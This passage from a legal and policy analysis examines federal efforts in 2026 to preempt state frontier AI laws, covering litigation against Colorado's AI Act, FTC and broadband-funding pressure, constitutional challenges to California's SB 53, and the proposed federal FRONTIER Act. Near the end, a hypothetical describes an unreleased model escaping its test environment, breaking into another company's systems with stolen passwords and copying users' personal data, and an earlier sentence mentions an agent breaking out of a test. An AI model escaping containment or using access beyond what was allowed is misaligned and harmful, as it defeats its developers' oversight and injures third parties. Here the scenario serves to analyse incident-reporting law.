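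But the FCC would first have to show that it has authority over AI models. The agency once tried to bar states from regulating how internet providers treat traffic, just after giving up most of its own authority over the subject. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not preempt state law where it lacked the power to regulate. A model that runs in a data center and answers questions over the internet is not obviously a communications service, so California would have a good argument that the same rule applies.

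### The case against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, covered AI used for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, rather than frontier AI specifically. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", assess the systems' effects and make disclosures. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation.

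xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its four claims:

- The law violated the First Amendment by making xAI alter the training and answers of its model, Grok, and publish statements about how it reduces bias.
- It regulated development outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
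- Its key terms were too vague, and it left the attorney general to define them later.
- It denied equal protection, because it restricted unintentional discrimination but exempted different treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. In its announcement, the department relied on the last of xAI's claims, equal protection. It objected to requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, and to the law's diversity exemption. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* also describes the government's complaint as two equal-protection arguments. Mondaq's *Colorado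 AI Law In Flux* (2026) says the department also made free-speech arguments.

The department's emphasis on equal protection is surprising, because the order had put interstate commerce and preemption first. The reason may be procedural, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join equal-protection cases about race or sex if they are of general public importance, and no comparable statute covers interstate commerce. The equal-protection argument is useless against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

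Three days later a magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had agreed on the terms. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though some lawyers described the order as a court blocking it. Under the agreement, the attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The agreement also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

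Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Mondaq describes it as a narrower law based on giving people notice, with a new start date of 1 January 2027.

The lawsuit probably sped up a change that was already likely, so the Justice Department deserves only part of the credit. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, after legislators failed to agree on amendments. A working group that Polis convened published a proposed replacement on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the effort to replace the law partly to federal pressure, which is plausible, but local businesses and some consumer advocates had also criticised the law since 2024.

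The litigation still affects the replacement law. Colorado's attorney general scheduled a hearing on his proposed rules for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Business groups then asked him to revisit the rules because of the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). If the case is still at the same stage on 1 January, the law will take effect but no one will be able to enforce it. Under the agreement, the attorney general could not later punish violations from that period, even if Colorado won. xAI and the federal government have therefore obtained many months without enforcement, although no judge has accepted their argument.

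### Broadband money

The government is threatening to withhold money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, which Congress created to extend fast internet access. S&P Global puts the program at $42.45 billion, of which about $21 billion is going to deployment. The order would make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for money not needed for deployment, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also directs every agency to consider whether it could require states to stop enforcing such laws while they receive its discretionary grants.

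The words about federal law could be an important limit. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Congress can attach conditions to money for states if the conditions are clear and related to the purpose of the spending. An agency can add only the conditions that Congress allowed, and Congress did not mention AI regulation when it set up the broadband program. The order responds to this problem by requiring Commerce to explain how different state AI laws could harm broadband networks and the applications that depend on them. That link is weak, because SB 53 requires developers to write safety documents, which hardly affects whether homes in rural California get fibre connections.

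A legally weak threat can still influence legislators. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Some legislatures were still sitting, so the final difference may be smaller.

The threat to broadband money doesn't seem to explain much of the fall, because there is little sign that the states with the most to lose held back more than others. The average state without a new AI law had $920.9 million in broadband funding, compared with $742.2 million for the average state with one, but California alone accounts for that difference. It had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026, and counting it among the states that had would change the averages to $779.6 million and $873.7 million, respectively. Party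 doesn't explain much either. Of the states under full Republican control, 61 percent had enacted AI laws, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

Brennen finds better evidence of an effect on what states chose to regulate. States moved towards child safety, data centers and consumer protection, and the order exempted the first two from its proposed statute. They might have done this anyway, because voters care about these subjects. But the exemptions don't cover frontier AI laws, so legislators who wanted to avoid a dispute with the White House had a reason not to pursue them.

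Even so, the order did not deter New York or Illinois from completing their frontier laws in 2026.

### The FTC's claim that federal law already displaces some state laws

The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July, just before a holiday weekend (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The public had until 31 July to comment. As far as is publicly known, the statement is still a proposal.

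The FTC bases its argument on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. People expect a model to pursue what they have asked for, so a developer deceives them if it secretly designs the model to pursue something else. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the ban covers intentional steering but not "hallucinations", the false answers that a model produces because of technical limitations. A developer that secretly steers a model because a state law requires it still violates the ban. The FTC (2026) concludes that federal law implicitly displaces such a state law wherever the two conflict, though it acknowledges that the FTC Act contains no express preemption.

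The weak point of this argument, known as conflict preemption, is its assumption that the developer changes its model secretly. A developer that tells its users it changed its model to obey a state law is not deceiving them, so it can obey both laws. The FTC would need to find a state law that both required the change and prevented the company from disclosing it.

The FTC could argue instead that state laws are an obstacle to Congress's goal of honest commerce. But every state has long had its own law on deceptive practices, and Congress has let those laws operate beside the federal one. It would be odd if the federal statute had all along been overriding state laws that also aim to protect consumers.

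The FTC's opinion would carry limited weight in court. An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it reads the law, but the statement doesn't bind companies as a valid rule would. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its approval of drug labels blocked lawsuits under state law. In 2024, the Court ended its general practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

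The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2026) told the FTC that the basic premise of its policy was false, because a company does not commit deception by complying with a state AI law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026) added that the agency cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place. It also argued that the policy would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC judge which model answers are accurate enough, and that disclaimers would make this problem worse. The objection to disclaimers makes them a less simple solution for developers, but it is an argument against the FTC's policy and does not support preemption.

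Finally, EFF worries that a vague statement lets officials pressure companies informally. The statement's most likely effect may be that a developer stops complying with a state law because it fears an FTC investigation, without a court ever considering the preemption argument.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier. The argument fits SB 53 even less well, because SB 53 doesn't tell developers what their models should answer. A developer might promise in its safety framework to make its model refuse questions about biological weapons, but a refusal is not a false answer. SB 53 also requires the developer to publish the framework, and that disclosure would answer the FTC's complaint.

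### The White House letter to Utah

The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the leadership of Utah's Senate about HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have protected whistleblowers. The White House opposed the whole bill and considered it impossible to fix. The bill did not become law.

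The letter had no legal force, so Utah could have ignored it. The bill might have failed anyway, since many bills do in Utah's short legislative session. But the White House had opposed a bill from its own party that resembled the laws of California and New York, and part of the bill concerned child safety, which the order had treated as a proper subject for states. Legislators in other states could reasonably conclude that the administration objected to state frontier AI laws in general.

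Axios reports that the White House has called legislators in other Republican states to change AI bills it dislikes. This pressure is quick, and states can't challenge it in court because it creates no order or rule. But it leaves existing laws in place and depends on legislators who want the president's goodwill. It did not stop frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois, where Democrats hold the legislature and the governor's office. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so the White House will have fewer sympathetic legislatures to call.

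### Whether frontier laws burden interstate commerce too much

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. The inference is called the dormant Commerce Clause. It matters to opponents of state AI laws because a developer could use it to challenge SB 53 without pointing to any federal statute on AI.

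The Supreme Court reconsidered the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce almost none, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Pork producers challenged the law and lost. The decision makes a challenge to SB 53 harder, but the justices disagreed enough that one might still succeed.

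#### Discrimination against other states

A state law that favours local businesses over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid. A state can save such a law only by showing that it serves a legitimate local purpose the state could not achieve without discriminating. The pork producers conceded that California's rule treated local and out-of-state farmers alike.

SB 53 also treats all developers alike, wherever they are based. Most of the leading developers are in California, so much of the burden falls on the state's own companies. A claim that the law discriminates against out-of-state developers therefore has almost no chance of succeeding.

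#### Regulation beyond the state's borders

Before *Ross*, companies often argued that a state law was automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states. In *Ross*, all nine justices rejected that argument as a general rule. The Court explained that the older cases mostly concerned protectionism, such as laws that tied local prices to prices elsewhere. Many ordinary state laws affect conduct outside the state, because a company that wants to sell in the state may change how it makes its product everywhere.

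The Court left room for a narrower argument against a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state. It interpreted *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) as an example, because Illinois had claimed the power to stop certain company takeovers even if none of the shareholders lived in the state.

SB 53 may be vulnerable here because it defines a frontier developer by the computation used in training, regardless of whether the developer has sales in California. A laboratory that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to Californians could argue that California had no business regulating it. A court would probably exempt that laboratory and leave the rest of the law in force. The argument wouldn't help the leading American developers much, because they all offer their models in California. xAI would be an especially poor plaintiff, because it told the Colorado court that its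 headquarters are in Palo Alto.

The distinction would matter much more if a state tried to stop a model from being offered or trained. A ban on offering a dangerous model to Californians would resemble the pork law, which regulated sales inside the state, and could survive even if a developer found it impractical to offer the model only in the other 49 states. A California order to stop a training run in Tennessee would look more like the Illinois law, and would be very vulnerable to legal challenge unless the developer's conduct had some strong connection to California.

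#### The Pike balancing test

Under the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down a law that doesn't discriminate if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. *Ross* left this test standing, but no clear majority agreed on how to use it. Three justices, including Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. The other six wanted to keep the balancing test for cases like this one. Five justices thought the producors had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but the producers lost because Barrett, one of the five, thought the costs and benefits could not be compared.

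A developer could therefore still ask a court to weigh SB 53's costs and benefits. Its first main argument about cost would be that any rule on development applies nationally in practice, because developers train one model for the whole country. Its second would be that the total cost of compliance rises as more states pass their own laws, although each law may look cheap on its own.

California would answer that SB 53 mostly requires developers to write and publish documents, which costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and that developers can use one framework for all three states. The benefit to weigh against that cost is a lower risk of a disaster that kills dozens of Californians. Judges might find it easier to weigh compliance costs against that benefit than against moral objections to cruelty, but they tend to defer to legislatures on safety.

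The benefit is uncertain, because nobody can show that publishing a framework has prevented a catastrophe. That uncertainty probably isn't enough to make a modest burden clearly excessive. Illinois's annual audits cost more, and requiring state approval before every release would impose a far greater burden. The laws that could slow frontier development the most are also the most vulnerable under this test.

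### Whether disclosure laws violate the First Amendment

Free speech includes a right not to speak. When a state forces somebody to say something, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. Few laws survive strict scrutiny. But in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court created an easier test for disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a business sells. The state then only has to show that the disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. A challenge to SB 53 could depend largely on which test the judge chose.

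The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, has decided several relevant cases about California laws:

- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it considered a law that made social-media companies report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It found that the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, and it ordered a preliminary injunction against those parts.
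- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it considered a duty on online businesses to assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the danger. The court held that this was probably unconstitutional because it made companies judge the content that children see.
- In November 2025 it suspended a law requiring companies to report their financial risks from climate change while it considered an appeal. It did not suspend a related law requiring them to report their emissions.

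A developer would compare SB 53's reports on catastrophic risk to these laws. Experts disagree strongly about whether AI could escape human control, and a company might not want to discuss this in public. SB 53's duty to assess a danger and describe the precautions also resembles the one in *NetChoice*.

California could distinguish SB 53 from the social-media law in *NetChoice*, which concerned how companies treat other people's speech and required them to judge that speech. SB 53 concerns the safety of a product the company built, and it lets the company choose its own standards. Drug manufacturers must also tell regulators about serious risks, even though experts may disagree about them. A large developer that has already published a safety policy would find it hard to argue that the state had forced it to discuss the subject.

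Courts could treat parts of SB 53 differently. A report that an incident took place, or that an outside evaluator tested a model, is a statement of fact, and a company's description of its own procedures is mostly factual too. The company's conclusion about catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, so it is the part most likely to receive strict scrutiny. A court could strike down the duty to disclose that conclusion and leave the incident reporting requirement and whistleblower protections in force.

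The closest AI case so far concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025. Jenner & Block report that a district court refused a preliminary injunction and that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The refusal is encouraging for California, but a court can refuse an injunction without finding the law valid. AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose facts about data, which is easier to defend than requiring them to disclose predictions about danger. If xAI won its appeal, SB 53 would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.

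A state law that controlled a model's answers would face a different objection, that it restricts speech. In the Colorado case, xAI argues that its decisions about how Grok answers deserve protection similar to that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as expression. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it doesn't prescribe answers.

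### Which laws the courts have stopped

Courts have struck down some AI laws but, as far as is publicly known, none that regulate frontier AI. In August 2025, for example, a federal judge held that California's ban on certain deceptive AI-generated election content violated the First Amendment. That law restricted what people could publish, which is much harder to justify than requiring a company to report an incident.

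xAI has been the most active challenger among the large developers. Besides its suits over AB 2013 and Colorado's law, it sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people (ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026)). None of these three suits concerns a frontier law.

The lack of a ruling is only weak evidence that the frontier laws are constitutional. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect by 4 December, and SB 53 had been in force for only 11 months. Some companies may have decided that complying costs less than a lawsuit that would draw attention to their safety practices. OpenAI would find it especially awkward to challenge SB 53 because in August it asked California to strengthen the law.

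### Who should decide

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, accepts that states may punish harmful uses of AI but argues that the federal government should regulate how companies develop models. Its strongest argument is democratic. People in Texas use the same model that was trained under California's rules, so California's legislators can affect a product for people who cannot vote for them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, has long argued that many different state laws would slow innovation and hurt small companies most. The frontier laws largely avoid hurting small companies most because they exempt them from the heavier duties.

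The democratic argument is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't give the president power to act in Congress's place. The whole country elected the senators who rejected the moratorium. If the FTC or the Commerce Department can achieve what the moratorium would have through a policy statement or a condition on broadband grants, the Senate's vote had very little effect. The objections from EPIC and EFF therefore don't depend on whether state AI laws are wise.

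The administration's lawsuits are easier to justify than its other methods, because a judge decides whether the state has violated the Constitution and the state can argue its side. But winning them would not create the national standard that Trump and the companies say they want. If a court struck down SB 53 now, no American law in force would require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident.

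## What Congress could put in place of state law

Congress can pass a statute that displaces state AI laws and puts federal duties in their place, which Trump's order could not do. Members of Congress have proposed several such statutes since 2025, but Congress had passed none by 4 December 2026. The early proposals would have removed state laws and put little in their place. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would replace them with much more, including a federal power to suspend a training run.

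### Preemption without a replacement

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted a version of it in that summer's budget bill. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) explains that this version would have taken federal funding away from states that enforced AI regulations. A state willing to lose the money could therefore have kept its laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the provision.

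Cruz said in September, after the vote, that his idea was "not at all dead", and supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the outline for a statute that Trump's order had called for. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or work against the national strategy for AI dominance. States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The White House opposed creating a new federal body to make rules for AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. If Congress had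 followed the outline, it could have overridden SB 53 without any federal agency taking over the law's functions.

By then Blackburn was leading a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. So at least one opponent of the moratorium was willing to override state law if Congress enacted protections in return.

### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an exchange of this kind on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and undergo audits twice a year. CAISI would have certified the auditors. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for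 three years but could still have regulated how people use the models.

This would have suspended existing state laws as well as new ones, although people often called it a freeze on new laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed AB 2013, California's law on training data, among the laws the draft would preempt. Her office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

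The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. Fiefia, the Republican whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, signed a letter against the freeze with 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The lawmakers predicted that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court.

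Their fear was reasonable, because it is hard to separate developing a model from deploying it. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

Two technology trade groups, BSA and ITI, supported the draft, but the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

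### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as SB 53, then groups developers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Group | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
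| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual compliance audit; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed organization to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

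The spending test covers some companies that SB 53 treats as small. A laboratory that had earned $100 million in three years while spending $2 billion would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under California's law. A laboratory that sold almost nothing would not have to publish one under either, however much it spent.

Federal officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the Act. The European Commission can already designate such a model.

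### A federal regulator and two audits

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the organizations that assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, and the bill would not protect the official from dismissal, so a secretary who disliked strict rules could probably prevent them.

The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This could be a large improvement on SB 53, which leaves the substance of a framework to the company. The size of the improvement would depend on the under secretary's rules, because the federal bill mostly lists subjects that a framework must address and doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must act.

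The annual compliance audit resembles the one Illinois will require. An outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the report. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's pay depend on the results.

For very large developers, the assessor would also judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning whether safeguards are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is difficult, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about it. The assessor would examine internal use as well as released models, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If the assessor recommended changes, the company would have 14 days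 to describe what it had done or planned to do.

The bill doesn't directly require the company to adopt the recommendations, although the under secretary's rules could in some circumstances. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The arrangement would start no earlier than a year after the government licensed an assessor able to take on a client, so a shortage of qualified organizations would delay it.

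### Incident reports, penalties and emergency orders

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The federal definition covers any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, while California's covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The federal definition doesn't specify what "loss of control" means, so developers and the under secretary could disagree about whether it includes an agent that broke out of a test but stopped when told to.

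The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went 30 days without a required framework could owe up to $30 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could do the same, though the federal government could take over a case by filing its own.

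The bill's strongest power would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. A company that disobeyed would face up to $10 million a day in penalties, and anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

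The company could demand a hearing and then challenge a final order in federal court, where a judge could review whether it was arbitrary. Anthropic had no comparable protection when Lutnick restricted Fable 5. These orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still give another reason, such as espionage, and use export law.

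### What Section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would forbid states and cities to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and of the results of its tests;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reports to a government about safety and security incidents.

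The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, but the clause's wording is less clear. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they were already in force. A developer would answer that a ban on *enforcing* state law makes sense only if it covers existing laws. The developer's reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but a court would begin with the text, and Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

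If the developer's reading is right, developers might have no enforceable duty for some months to report an incident to anyone in the United States. Section 9 has no delayed start, so the state laws would lose force as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit, and the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for incident reports.

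The clause would also leave a longer-lasting gap, because it protects everyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. If models below that threshold became dangerous, states could not require their developers to disclose catastrophic risks, even though the federal duties would not apply to them. Section 9 has no end date, unlike the June draft's freeze, which would have ended after three years.

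The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the June draft, however, and its savings clauses protect several kinds of state law:

- general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include the unfair-competition and nuisance laws California is using against OpenAI;
- laws on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers' training, testing or release of models;
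- laws protecting minors;
- rules for a state's own purchase and use of AI.

The last of these could matter more than it seems, because a state might refuse to buy a model unless its developer accepted a stricter audit. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because it concerns training data in general, not catastrophic risk. So would SB 53's whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, came to support the new bill because of the narrower clause, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

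Section 9(b) may even leave room for laws more demanding than SB 53, such as SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. That requirement involves no disclosure, audit or incident report, though a developer could still argue that it obstructed the federal scheme. A state licence for frontier models would almost certainly fail, because the second area covers required approvals. Even so, it would be odd if Congress stopped states from requiring developers to publish documents but left states free to regulate the models directly.

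### Trahan's revision

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change the Act from a ceiling on state protections to a floor, so states could keep more protective laws and the Act would displace only weaker ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she also wanted wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with little human work. Developers do this inside the company, often long before a release, so state laws that apply only once a product goes on sale would not cover it.

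Trahan had not released the text of the new bill by the end of November, so important details remain open. For example, most developers now use AI to write code, so the bill would need to specify how much of the work an AI system must do before the new duties apply. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may need him less after the Democrats' victory in November, but Trump would probably veto a bill with only Democratic support.

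Other Democrats want a floor too. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### One audit under three kinds of federal law

Illinois's annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. If a federal law requiring an audit only every second year took effect the same day, a developer's audit obligations would depend on how Congress had written the preemption clause.

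| Preemption clause | 2028 to 2030 | From 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | An audit every second year; Illinois can't enforce its own rule | The same, until Congress changes the law |
| Floor | An audit every year | An audit every year, or more if Illinois tightens its rule |
| Three-year freeze | An audit every second year | An audit every year again, unless Congress renews the freeze |

Under the floor, one audit a year could satisfy both laws if the auditor met both sets of requirements. A developer can't easily follow its safety framework in Illinois alone, so the annual audit would in practice cover the whole company. One strict state could therefore set the standard for the country. Supporters of a floor want this outcome, while industry objects to it.

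The freeze would leave Illinois's law on the books, and the state could normally enforce it again once the federal ban expired. But developers would have three years to lobby for the ban's renewal, and Illinois would have no experience with its own audits to draw on when defending them.

The FRONTIER Act's audits are at least as frequent as Illinois's, and its assessments of the largest developers are more demanding. States would lose little at first under a federal ceiling, but they would lose more later if another incident revealed a weakness in the federal rules and Congress took years to correct it.

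### Who decides what is more protective

An annual audit is more protective than one every two years if everything else is equal. It is harder to compare an annual audit of a company's paperwork with a less frequent one that includes tests of unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the question of who would make such comparisons among the unresolved issues in Trahan's plan.

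Unless Congress named someone else, a judge would decide whether federal law preempts the state law. A developer could sue to block the state law, or ignore it and raise preemption as a defense when the state sued. Different courts might reach different answers, and developers would not know for years which audit they had to undergo.

Congress has let both courts and agencies decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. The federal rules on medical privacy define when a state law is "more stringent" and leave courts to apply the definition. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, on financial privacy, gives the decision to a federal agency. An agency would be quicker and more consistent, but the obvious choice here is the under secretary, who would answer to the commerce secretary. An administration hostile to state AI laws could find that few of them were more protective,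 which would turn Trahan's floor back into something close to a ceiling.

Congress would also have to say whether to compare state and federal law as a whole or provision by provision. If New York had a faster reporting deadline but weaker audit requirements than the federal law, comparing provision by provision would keep the state's deadline and displace its audit requirements, while comparing the laws as a whole could keep or displace both.

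### The argument for one rule

Obernolte argues that preemption would give companies uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI.

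The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions that preemption would speed up adoption and that adoption would raise productivity. Even if both are right, the figure is of little use in judging the FRONTIER Act. Wagener estimated the effect of preempting state AI laws in general, and CCIA had counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Section 9(b) would displace only a few laws, which regulate the companies that build frontier models. SB 53 places no duties on a hospital or bank deciding whether to use AI.

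Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, made a more practical argument on 1 December. He said that some state laws require a website to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information it could use to do so, and that small companies may withdraw from a state whose rules cost too much (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These are real problems, but the FRONTIER Act would solve neither, because it would leave in place laws that protect minors, and the frontier laws already exempt smaller companies from their heavier duties.

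For frontier developers, the better argument for a ceiling is that a floor would not stop more states from adding their own definitions, auditors and deadlines. Safety staff who prepare several versions of the same report have less time to examine models.

### The states' argument

State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and show Congress which ones work. The frontier laws partly support this, since the FRONTIER Act borrows SB 53's definitions, New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's annual audit. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, the Act's drafters would have had much less to copy. Fiefia also objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which applies even more strongly to a ceiling with no end date.

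Fiefia would have Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides the work in much the same way. But he also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require safety protocols and incident reports from frontier developers, even though his division would leave such requirements to Congress. The two positions are compatible if he sees the Utah bill as a temporary measure until Congress acts.

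Butler, who directs EPIC, wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law, without barring states from passing stricter laws. Courts would resolve any direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would in practice face one standard. However, developers would have to accept the strictest version of each rule, and a state could still go further the next year.

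## One incident under American and European law

Unless Congress passes one of these bills, a developer in California that loses control of a model has to work out its duties under several laws at once. Suppose this happens in January 2027, just after New York's RAISE Act takes effect. The developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model gets out of its test environment, enters another company's systems with stolen passwords and copies files that include the names and email addresses of users in France and Germany. Nobody is physically hurt, and the other company spends $3 million on repairs.

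The developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model and had $20 billion of revenue in 2026, so it counts as large in both California and New York. It also sells older frontier models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

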